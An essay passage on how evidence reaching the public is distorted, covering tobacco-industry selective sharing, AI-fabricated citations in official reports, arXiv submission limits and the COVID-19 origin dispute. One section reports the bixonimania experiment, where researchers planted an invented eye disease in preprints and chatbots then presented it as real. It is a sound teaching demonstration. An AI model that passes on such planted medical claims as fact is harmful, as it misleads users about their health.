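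Agencies can respond by checking identities, and the air district is considering requiring every commenter to prove they are human. Such checks burden the people online comments were meant to include, such as shift workers, carers and anyone with reason to fear giving a name. The alternative is to collect arguments and measure public support separately. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies are legally meant to weigh the substance of comments, not their number, and that few comments in the largest batches contain anything useful for improving a rule. An agency could keep an open, even anonymous, channel for arguments, since a good point is equally good whoever or whatever wrote it. If it also wanted to know how many people agree, it could survey a thousand randomly chosen residents. The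 result would be accurate to about three percentage points if most of them replied, and no campaign could add its supporters to the sample.

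## Scientific research: selected findings and fabricated sources

People who read about research see only some of the studies, and a campaign can often choose which ones. The American tobacco industry did this from the 1950s onward.

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of six large tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and agreed to answer the medical evidence with scientific evidence that suited them. In 1954 they put the geneticist C. C. Little in charge of a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. That year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research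 and questioned the rest. The companies' own researchers had already linked smoking to health risks.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws largely on the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway to distinguish two methods the tobacco industry used. In selective sharing, the industry promoted independent research that suited it. In biased production, it paid for research and published only the results it liked. Neither method required anyone to falsify anything. The industry's research committee even supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly tied asbestos to lung cancer. Hueper's finding was true, and it was useful to the industry because a second cause of lung cancer made the role of cigarettes easier to obscure.

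It is hard to tell from the historical record how much difference this made. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and the companies also gave money to politicians, so regulation might have come slowly anyway. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove a propagandist while keeping everything else the same.

### A model of selective sharing

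The scientists in the model choose between two treatments. They know that the old one works 50% of the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, say 55% or 45%, and they don't know which. (In fact it is 55%.) Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. Those who think it probably is better try it on a set number of patients, while the others stay with the old treatment and learn nothing new from it. The scientists then share results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone updates their beliefs. A run ends when all of them have given up on the new treatment or all are almost certain that it is better.

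They update by Bayes' rule. A patient recovers with probability 0.55 if the new treatment is better and 0.45 if it is worse, so each recovery multiplies the odds that it is better by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. The update therefore depends only on the surplus of recoveries over failures. A scientist who starts at even odds and sees six recoveries in ten patients, a surplus of two, ends up about 60% confident that the new treatment is better.

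Policymakers do no research. They start with an average confidence of 25% that the new treatment is better, listen to some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by the same rule as the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and, in each round, shows all the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly. In the tobacco case, the theory that the new treatment is better corresponds to the theory that smoking causes cancer, which was true but unwelcome to the tobacco industry.

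Without a propagandist, the policymakers lag a little behind the scientists but reach the truth. When a propagandist is added, in many settings every scientist becomes more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers become nearly certain of the opposite. Nobody in the model does bad science or hides a result, and the policymakers respond rationally to each piece of evidence they receive.

### What a reader of the wrong studies concludes

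Suppose 100 teams each try the new treatment on 10 patients. Although it works 55% of the time, by chance about 26 teams will see fewer than half their patients recover. A reader who sees only those 26 studies will count roughly 91 recoveries and 169 failures. If that reader started at even odds, Bayes' rule now gives odds of millions to one that the treatment is worse than the old one. A reader of all 100 studies would see about 550 recoveries in 1,000 patients and be even more certain that the treatment is better.

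Most policymakers would fall somewhere between these readers. One who reads a random half of the studies and then receives the propagandist's 26 would see a surplus of about 50 recoveries in the first group and 78 failures in the second, and so end up at odds of nearly 300 to one against a treatment that works. The policymaker would need to read almost four-fifths of the literature for the recoveries to offset the failures. This is partly because some of the 26 studies were already in the random sample and are counted twice. A reader who counted every study once would need to read about 44%. Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting and found that the propagandist was weaker but had much the same effect.

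The size of the studies makes an enormous difference. The table divides the same 1,000 patients in four ways.

| Patients in each study | Number of studies | Studies in which fewer than half recover | Average recovery rate in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 450 | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | about 26 | 35% |
| 100 | 10 | one or two | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost never | just under 50% |

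An honest study of 100 patients has about a 13% chance of pointing the wrong way, compared with 26% for a study of 10. If 1,000 patients are divided into studies of 100 instead of 10, there are also only a tenth as many studies to choose from, and the misleading results are much closer to the truth. A propagandist then has one or two studies with mediocre results to cite, instead of 26 with bad ones. At the other extreme, someone who runs 1,000 one-patient studies and reports only the failures can make it seem that the treatment has never worked.

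A reader who knew how many studies existed could correct for the selection. If the new treatment were worse than the old one, about 50 of the 100 small studies would have gone against it, so a propagandist who could find only 26 has unintentionally supplied good evidence that the treatment works. The policymakers in the model don't reason this way, because they take each result at face value without asking how it reached them.

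This is the most unrealistic part of the model, since many real officials would discount a pamphlet from a cigarette company. But propaganda can be hard to discount, because propagandists often pose as credentialed scientists and some really do have the credentials. Weatherall and O'Connor had also shown in earlier work that some seemingly sensible rules for handling unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

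### Who else selects

More research does not necessarily help. If the field grows but policymakers keep listening to the same number of scientists, the extra scientists mostly give the propagandist more stray results to pick from. Long debates can also help the propagandist. If the propagandist is moving policymakers away from the correct theory faster than the scientists are moving them toward it, every extra round of debate does more damage. A long debate may then harm the public even if it helps the scientists. Earlier work on such models had found that scientists often do better when they take their time to agree, because a quick consensus may settle on the wrong theory.

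Biased production works too, and a propagandist with a fixed budget does best to spend it on the smallest possible studies. But Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing is often the better choice for an industry when the field is large and the question hard. It costs little, is hard to detect, and uses work by scientists who can't be accused of taking the industry's money. A company that does want to fund research can look for honest scientists whose methods already tend to produce results in its favour. Makers of certain heart drugs, for example, funded studies that measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats. They did, but later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing people.

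Journalists can unintentionally produce a weaker version of the same distortion. From 1949 to 1987, the FCC required American broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. The tobacco industry used the rule to insist on coverage of its science. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but this "fair" reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than reporting two results at random, and often made them much less accurate.

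Weatherall and colleagues concede that a model cannot prove that the strategy delayed tobacco regulation. But combined with the documents that Oreskes and Conway found, their model makes this claim considerably more plausible, because it removes the main reason for doubt, which was that honest studies reported accurately might not be able to mislead people much.

### Sources that do not exist

Fabricating sources, unlike selecting findings, doesn't require real studies, and officials have been doing it by accident since chatbots became common. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes three examples in official documents released between May 2025 and April 2026.

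By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) were incorrect in a threat report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Journalists found that at least 6 of the 67 academic citations (about 9%) in the South African government's draft national AI policy were fabricated. A White House assessment of children's health cited studies that did not exist and misattributed others. *The Washington Post* found that dozens of the assessment's footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations it generates.

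These counts measure slightly different things. ENISA's 26 are faulty footnotes of every kind, and some of the sources were probably real, because the agency's revised version corrected some links. The South African figure is the minimum number of invented sources in a draft that South Africa withdrew. None of the counts shows that a policy was based on an invented paper, and a statement with a wrong footnote may still be correct. But officials who don't notice that a source doesn't exist can't have read it, which is a good reason to wonder how they chose the statement it was cited for.

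The errors arise because a language model working from memory generates a plausible author, title and journal in the same way that it generates any other text. George cites a 2023 study of literature reviews written by ChatGPT, in which 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Many of the genuine citations contained substantive errors, so only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's citations and three-fifths of GPT-4's were entirely sound. In a 2025 experiment on mental health topics, GPT-4o still invented roughly one citation in five. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an official would get today, especially from a tool that looks up its sources before writing. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o also invented more citations on specialised topics, where a minister's staff are least likely to spot a fake, than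 on familiar ones. That finding may hold for longer than the percentages.

### A disease that someone made up

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students where chatbots get their information. In early 2024 her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much blue light. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them).

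The team made the hoax easy to spot. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists some of the clues. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the university is in a city that does not exist. The authors thank colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. The methods section states that the whole paper is made up.

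By April 2024 the condition had appeared in chatbot answers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. Some of these answers were replies to questions that already named the disease, which makes it fairly easy to get a chatbot to treat it as real. Others were replies to people who described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström says that a chatbot given only the symptoms would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after the user ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

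Researchers then cited the preprints, and a peer-reviewed paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. The journal retracted the paper only after a reporter asked about it. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that the researchers had used AI tools to compile their references. If so, the claim passed from the preprints to chatbots, then to the paper, and back to chatbots. Her suspicion is likely correct but unproven, since careless authors were copying references they had not read long before chatbots existed.

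The experiment was limited, since nobody measured how often chatbots mentioned the disease or whether anyone changed their treatment because of it. But it does show that two blog posts and two absurd preprints were enough to get a false medical claim into chatbots' answers, apparently because almost nothing else on the internet used the disease's name. A false claim about measles would have had to compete with millions of accurate pages. How such errors spread among people who use the same few AI assistants is a separate and larger problem.

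### Paper mills and the limit at arXiv

Paper mills are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Journals retracted a record of more than 10,000 papers in 2023, which George attributes largely to paper mills. Roughly 8,000 of those papers came from one publisher. Retraction counts include only the bad papers that somebody caught, so the record partly reflects that publisher's clean-up. It is probably also weak evidence about AI, because most of those papers were probably finished before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

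Researchers buy such papers because employers count them. Sobkowicz attributes this to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Universities use publication and citation counts to decide whom to hire and promote, so researchers shift their effort from finding things out to raising the counts. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes how easily someone can raise them. For the study, a team invented a scientist at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news under that name, and uploaded them to preprint servers. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, then listed the invented scientist as the 36th most cited in that field.

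AI has put preprint servers under strain. The largest is arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv announced that it would limit how much each person can submit from 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

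arXiv now limits each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Gault (2026), in 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about salami papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking a disproportionate share of moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The server had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

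arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record and 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether arXiv's limit on submissions per author has slowed growth. The total may also be the wrong measure, because the limit affects only people who would otherwise have submitted three or more papers and is meant to share out the moderators' time. A better test would be whether good papers now get through faster.

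As the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Ten colleagues could still submit twenty papers a month.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit on principle. In Avasthi's view, researchers who use AI tools and automated laboratories can now go from question to result in days, and this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. Under the new rule, the time volunteers can spare determines how much science enters the record. Rejected papers also count towards the monthly limit of two, so an honest author who misjudges what arXiv will accept loses half the month's allowance.

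The objection is fair, but moderators' time was limited before arXiv made any rule. Sobkowicz defines the resilience of science as its capacity to absorb disturbance and still do its essential job, and says this depends partly on verification capacity. AI has made papers much easier to write, but not yet equally easy to judge. Without a limit, moderators would have to let more papers through unread or keep everyone waiting. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, was blunter. Its director, Cohen (2026), says it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators.

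### Why checking catches only one of them

Checking an individual source can reveal that it is fabricated. A program can look up every footnote in a government report and flag those that match no known publication, and George points out that publishers already run such automated screening. George proposes that governments require this audit before they publish research, as they require financial audits of their budgets. The audit would have caught the South African citations but not bixonimania, because the preprints existed and a reference to them would have matched. Detecting that fabrication required reading a few lines of the paper.

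Selection leaves no such evidence because each selected study can be genuine, just as each post about a death after vaccination can be true and pass a fact-check. An auditor who examined the 26 unfavourable studies in the worked example would find real patients, honest scientists and correct arithmetic in every one. Readers are deceived because the other 74 are missing, so the remedies have to make missing studies visible or reduce the number of misleading ones.

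Preregistration makes unpublished studies visible because researchers publicly record what they will test, on how many people and with what analysis, before they collect any data. If 100 studies were registered and only some were published, a reader can ask what happened to the rest. The record also exposes p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that worked. Sobkowicz cites a demonstration that this undisclosed flexibility can raise the rate of false positives from the nominal 5% to about 60%. When a large team repeated published psychology experiments, only 36 of 97 significant results held up.

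Full publication helps most against biased production, in which a company or a disappointed scientist withholds unwelcome results. It cannot stop selective sharing, because every study in the model of selective sharing was already public. But it lets someone combine all the results in a meta-analysis, which in the example would report 550 recoveries among 1,000 patients. Policymakers would then need to read one document instead of 79, though they would have to trust the scientific body that compiled it.

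Larger studies help even if nobody reads the registry or the meta-analysis, because they give a propagandist few misleading results to quote. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and that universities give more credit for a strong study that finds no effect than for several weak ones with surprising results. The arXiv limit supports this by making it slightly less rewarding to split a study into several papers. It could also do some harm if researchers use their two submissions a month for their most striking results and never post the null ones.

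### What honest researchers pay

Checking references takes the least effort of these measures, and it mainly hurts careless authors. Software that tries to detect AI-written text is riskier. George warns that its false positives can unfairly damage reputations. Even when the software is right, a researcher writing in a second language may have a good reason to ask a chatbot for help. An endorsement rule doesn't hinder a doctoral student whose supervisor has used arXiv for years, but it is a serious obstacle for someone who works alone.

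Preregistration takes time and makes it awkward to follow up an unexpected finding, though researchers can still do so if they label the result exploratory. Publishing null results takes weeks of writing that few hiring committees reward. A scientist who does both while competitors don't will have a more honest record and quite possibly a worse career, so asking individuals to volunteer is unlikely to achieve much until employers and funders change how they evaluate scientists.

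Large studies cost the most. A team that must recruit 100 patients instead of 10 can ask a tenth as many questions with the same money, and for a rare disease there may not be 100 patients to recruit. Concentrating the money also gives more power to the committees that award it. Sobkowicz cites a field experiment in which grant evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower ratings, and an analysis of 65 million papers, patents and software products in which small teams tended to open new directions while large teams developed existing ideas. Funders who followed the advice in every field would leave propagandists fewer stray results to use, but they might also lose some of the discoveries small teams would have made.

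Weatherall and colleagues mention that small teams could instead pool their results before publishing. Ten teams with 10 patients each would then produce one study of 100, and no one could quote only the team whose results were misleading by chance. The teams would keep more independence than in a single large project. But all ten would have to wait for the slowest, and they would share one publication in a system that judges researchers partly by how many papers they publish.

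## The origin of COVID-19: trust in institutions that may be wrong

Few people can interpret a coronavirus genome or inspect a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors recorded the first cases of COVID-19. Almost everyone with an opinion on where the virus came from has therefore relied on other people's accounts. The two main hypotheses are natural spillover, in which the virus passed to people from an animal, and a research accident, in which it reached them through scientists' work. Much of the public argument ignored the fact that an accident would not require anyone to have made the virus, since a researcher could have caught a natural one while collecting samples from bats.

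### A letter in The Lancet

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, in support of their colleagues in China. They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and cited early studies of the virus's genome. They declared no competing interests.

Peter Daszak, the zoologist who organised the letter, led EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studies viruses in wildlife. Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021) reports that Daszak had funded and worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the accident hypothesis, for years. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that obtained Daszak's emails, reports in *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force* that he also drafted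 the letter and did not want it to look like a political statement.

Readers in February 2020 had good reason to believe the letter, which came from 27 named experts in a respected journal. But evidence that a virus came from wildlife does not show how it reached people. The signatures also became weaker evidence once readers learned that the drafter had an undeclared stake in the answer. An undeclared interest doesn't make a claim false, though, and most of the scientific evidence published since has favoured a natural origin.

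Scientists were also less united in private. Anthony Fauci, who then ran the US government's infectious disease institute, discussed the virus's origin with prominent scientists on 1 February 2020 and wrote in his notes that "there was not total agreement" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'*, 2026). He later became almost certain that the virus had jumped naturally between species, though he kept an open mind about a lab leak. Many scientists regard this as an ordinary change of mind in response to evidence. *Breaking Trust*, a 2026 review of American officials' communication during the pandemic, criticizes Fauci for continuing to promote one explanation without publicly acknowledging that a competing hypothesis existed. Fauci may have had good grounds for his conclusion and still have told the public too little about how uncertain it was.

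*The Lancet* published a longer disclosure from Daszak in June 2021, 16 months after the letter. The disclosure described EcoHealth's work on bat coronaviruses in China but did not explicitly mention the Wuhan institute. The journal also removed Daszak from its group investigating the pandemic's origins, which he had chaired.

The next month, 24 of the original 27 signatories wrote a second letter. *Science, not speculation, is essential to determine how SARS-CoV-2 reached humans* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) described their earlier claim as a "working view" that the virus most likely came from nature, and added that "Opinions, however, are neither data nor conclusions". Daszak's statement still did not name the Wuhan institute, but two other signatories now disclosed past or present links with it. Sixteen other scientists replied in *The Lancet* that research-related hypotheses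 "are not misinformation or conjecture" (South China Morning Post, *Jury still out on lab-leak Covid-19 origins, researchers say in Lancet letter*).

### Facebook's rule

Facebook based a moderation rule on the experts' apparent agreement. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, it added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of claims it would remove as false. The same list included the claims that vaccines are toxic and that they cause autism. Facebook could also remove groups and accounts that repeatedly shared such claims.

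On 26 May, 107 days after the rule took effect, Facebook announced that it would stop removing the claim "in light of ongoing investigations" into the virus's origin. Both notices appear in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), which the company kept updating.

Taken literally, the rule did not cover the escape of a natural virus. But a user who read that Facebook was deleting false claims about the origin could hardly have been expected to notice that. The deeper mistake was to treat an open question like a settled one. Decades of large studies contradict the claim that vaccines cause autism, whereas in February 2021 the WHO's investigators were still in China. Facebook could have attached a note explaining the state of the evidence, which would have been much easier to revise later. (Its owner, Meta, has since replaced its American fact-checkers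 with notes written by users.)

### Two investigations by the WHO

In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked it to help identify the virus's "zoonotic source", meaning the animal it came from. The request largely assumed a natural origin. It became the mandate for the joint study carried out in early 2021 by Chinese experts and international experts, including Daszak (WHO, 2021).

The joint report came out on 30 March 2021. According to DW's *COVID* (2021), it judged spread from bats through another animal to be the most plausible explanation and a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". The United States and 13 other countries complained that the experts had been given too little access. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the assessment of a possible leak had not been "extensive enough" and that all hypotheses remained open (UN News, 2021). UN News' *UN health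 agency urges support for new COVID-19 origins studies* (2021) reports that, by August, a review of the report had found too little evidence to rule out any of them.

Someone who wanted to "trust the WHO" that spring would have had to choose between its expert report and its director-general. The director-general's doubts were probably the best reason to trust the organisation, because they showed it could publicly question a convenient result.

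Tedros then set up a permanent panel of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which reported in June 2025 after more than three years of work. It found that "the weight of available evidence" suggests natural spillover. According to WHO (2025), however, China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. SAGO therefore left the question of the origin open.

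Health Policy Watch reports that SAGO ruled out imported frozen food as the source of the virus, an explanation China had promoted, and found little support for deliberate manipulation. The panel was not unanimous. One member resigned that week and three asked to have their names removed, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *WHO experts issue final report on COVID-19’s origin*.

### Intelligence agencies and their stated confidence

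American intelligence agencies have disagreed with each other throughout, and they attach a level of confidence to each judgement. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or hard to corroborate, so an agency can think a leak is more likely than not and still consider the evidence poor.

U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes the U.S. intelligence agencies' positions on 17 January 2025. The CIA, with low confidence, had just joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a research-related origin. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments, favoured a natural one. All of them considered both hypotheses plausible. News reports at the time said the CIA's change was not based on new intelligence. According to the memo, two agencies had changed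 their confidence levels because of new reporting, but officials blacked out which two and why.

Political leaders have since dropped these qualifications. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced some government pages about COVID-19 with one that called a lab leak the pandemic's true origin. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Another notice, in the same office's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), calls the Wuhan research "widely viewed" as the source of a leak, a phrase that describes opinion.

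The records support a weaker conclusion. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes one of them, a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which found that the Wuhan institute had all the conditions needed for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus. That makes an accident possible but doesn't show that one happened. Other documents reflect better on the intelligence officials. Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard’s claims about US funding biolabs worldwide draw response* reports that the officials considered Fauci as an outside reviewer but rejected the idea because people would see a conflict of interest.

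### The evidence at the end of 2026

According to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), virologists who study how pandemics start are much less divided than the intelligence agencies, and most favour an animal origin. Two studies published in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, not the laboratory. A 2024 study found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible wildlife in the same part of the market.

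Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on these studies, put the chance of such a cluster arising by coincidence after a lab leak at 1 in 10,000. The probability that the virus leaked from a lab is a different number, because it also depends on how likely each origin was to begin with. The estimate also relies on the early case records. If doctors looked hardest for patients with a link to the market, the cluster would partly reflect where they looked. And nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

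Natural spillover is therefore the better-supported hypothesis, but a laboratory accident remains possible. Much of the missing evidence could come only from China, whose government denies that a leak occurred.

The dispute still involves both real misconduct and weak accusations. In August 2026 a former senior adviser to Fauci pleaded guilty to plotting to conceal federal records related to research on the pandemic's origins (ABC News, *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records*, 2026). Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, has demanded that *Nature Medicine* investigate alleged ghostwriting of an influential 2020 paper it published arguing against a laboratory origin. Sanders (2026) argues in *The NIH's bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand* that the journal should refuse because Bhattacharya's letter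 offers no evidence.

### Trust and warranted trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. She has long objected to the common complaint that society needs to rebuild trust, because more trust is not a sensible aim in itself when trusting a dishonest or incompetent person is a mistake. Whether trust is warranted also depends on the subject. It can be reasonable to trust a virologist about genomes but not about whether that virologist's own funding creates a conflict of interest.

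Suppose a health agency makes 100 statements, and people cannot tell which are correct. A publicity campaign then raises the share of the statements that people believe from 60% to 80%. If 95 of the statements are correct, the campaign adds 19 true beliefs and 1 false one. If only 40 are correct, it adds 8 true beliefs and 12 false ones. Trust rises by the same amount in both cases, so measuring trust alone would not reveal the difference.

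An agency that is usually right can still be wrong about a new disease, when there is little evidence and people most want an answer. A campaign in early 2021 to increase trust in health authorities would probably have done a lot of good by encouraging vaccination, while also making many people too sure that scientists had ruled out a laboratory accident.

O'Neill advises institutions to give people evidence they can use to judge whether to trust them. Declared interests and stated levels of confidence are both evidence of this kind. By this standard, the intelligence agencies' low-confidence judgements were better than the *Lancet* letter, even if more of the agencies turn out to be wrong about the virus's origin.

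### What trust surveys measure

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 40% of respondents across 48 countries and territories said they trusted most news most of the time. The figure had not changed for three years, and by country it ranged from 67% in Finland to 22% in Greece and Hungary. In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, 39% of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government and 44% reported low or no trust. Trust was higher in the police (63%) and lower in political parties (24%).

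These surveys record what people are willing to say about their general attitude. They are useful for following one country over time, but they don't show whether the attitude is deserved. Greeks may be too suspicious of good newspapers or may have judged bad ones accurately. If some people came to trust medical journals less after learning about Daszak's undeclared interest, a survey would record the same fall as if they had believed a lie about the journals.

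People's general attitudes also predict their behavior poorly. The writer Cory Doctorow distrusts drug companies and their regulators, yet has had many COVID vaccinations. Answers about trust in government may partly reflect other things, such as whether people feel listened to. In the OECD survey, 69% of people who felt they had a say in government decisions trusted the government, compared with 22% of those who did not. To measure whether trust is warranted, a survey would have to compare people's trust in particular institutions with how often those institutions had been right, and neither of these surveys attempts that.

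### Do false claims cause distrust, or result from it?

Many misinformation researchers believe that organised falsehood destroys trust that experts deserve. Nieman Lab's *How big a threat does misinformation pose to democracy?* (2023) describes a paper by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, who argue that democracy depends on shared knowledge, which disinformation campaigns undermine. They find a recurring pattern of attacks on scientists, including threats, selective quotation of private emails, frivolous requests for records, and complaints of misconduct to universities. There is evidence that the tobacco industry organised such complaints against tobacco researchers.

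The philosopher Dan Williams takes nearly the opposite view, that misinformation is more often a symptom than a cause. People who already distrust institutions, sometimes with good reason, look for content that confirms their suspicions. Doctorow (2026), in *The actual epistemic crisis*, makes a similar argument about regulators. People who cannot check a drug's safety themselves can still see whether former drug company executives run the agency that regulates it. Doctorow thinks corporations captured many regulators long ago, and gives the opioid scandal as an example. He calls AI fakery an "opportunistic infection" because he thinks it exploits damage that already existed.

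The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If false claims cause distrust, trust should fall after a campaign against an institution even if the institution performed well, and people randomly assigned to see the claims should end up with less trust than people who weren't. If institutional failure causes distrust, distrust should follow real failures and be highest among the people they harmed. The same false story should also have little effect on trust where institutions have a good record, and trust should recover when a bad institution reforms.

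The evidence does not fit either account perfectly. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a fake vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news in propaganda against vaccines, and the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that vaccination fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support. The abuse was real and preceded the propaganda, but the regional pattern suggests that propaganda, or prior sympathy with the people spreading it, strongly affected how much vaccination fell.

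American opinion is also hard to explain by institutional failure alone. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in late 2024, while the share among Democrats fell only from 91% to 88%, even though both groups lived through the same official mistakes. Partisan attacks on scientists could explain the difference, but so could a reasonable Republican belief that many scientists had taken the other side.

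Williams and Doctorow's diagnosis fits the first two years of the origin dispute better than Lewandowsky's. The scientists who wrote to *The Lancet* and the managers at Facebook thought they were defending the public against misinformation, but they gave people a real reason for distrust. *Between conspiracy and critique* (Vorlíček, 2026) similarly concludes that global health institutions at first treated any criticism as illegitimate, and that the argument later narrowed to individuals and technicalities, which prevented deeper scrutiny of how science and security are entangled. Lewandowsky's diagnosis fits the period since 2025 better, because the US government has been presenting as established fact a claim that its own agencies had held with low to moderate confidence.

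Even the tactics are hard to classify. Lewandowsky and colleagues list records requests among the ways to harass scientists, and some requests surely are harassment. But U.S. Right to Know used a records request and a lawsuit to obtain the 2025 intelligence memo, which shows more disagreement than politicians on either side usually admit.

### Reducing false beliefs or increasing true ones

In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that efforts to improve what people believe should concentrate on getting them to accept reliable news. Their simple model has a score that rises when someone accepts reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. Removing misinformation can raise the score only slightly, because most people see little of it.

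Suppose a person sees 1,000 news items, of which 5% are unreliable, and believes 30% of the unreliable ones, or 15 items. If the person also accepts 60% of the 950 reliable items, they reject the other 380. Ending all belief in the unreliable items would change no more beliefs than raising acceptance of the reliable ones from 60% to about 61.6%. The person therefore has far more room to improve by accepting more reliable news than by rejecting more misinformation.

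The result depends on how rare misinformation is. For someone whose news is 20% unreliable, ending belief in the unreliable part would be worth 7.5 percentage points. Exposure is very uneven, so an average can hide a small group for whom misinformation is a serious problem.

The main objection to the argument is that it counts all beliefs equally. Someone who wrongly believes that drinking bleach cures COVID-19 may die, while someone who doubts an accurate report about a trade agreement will probably come to no harm. If each false belief does 10 times as much harm as a missed truth, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by about 16 points to compensate. If it does more than about 25 times as much harm, even complete acceptance would not be enough. One false belief can also reduce acceptance of reliable news, because a parent who decides that vaccines are toxic will then reject dozens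 of accurate reports.

The model doesn't include the cost of either approach, and gaining 1.6 points of acceptance might be harder than it sounds. It also requires someone to sort the news into reliable and unreliable. In March 2021 a post suggesting that scientists had modified the virus would have counted as unreliable on Facebook, while a *Lancet* letter that overstated its case would have counted as reliable.

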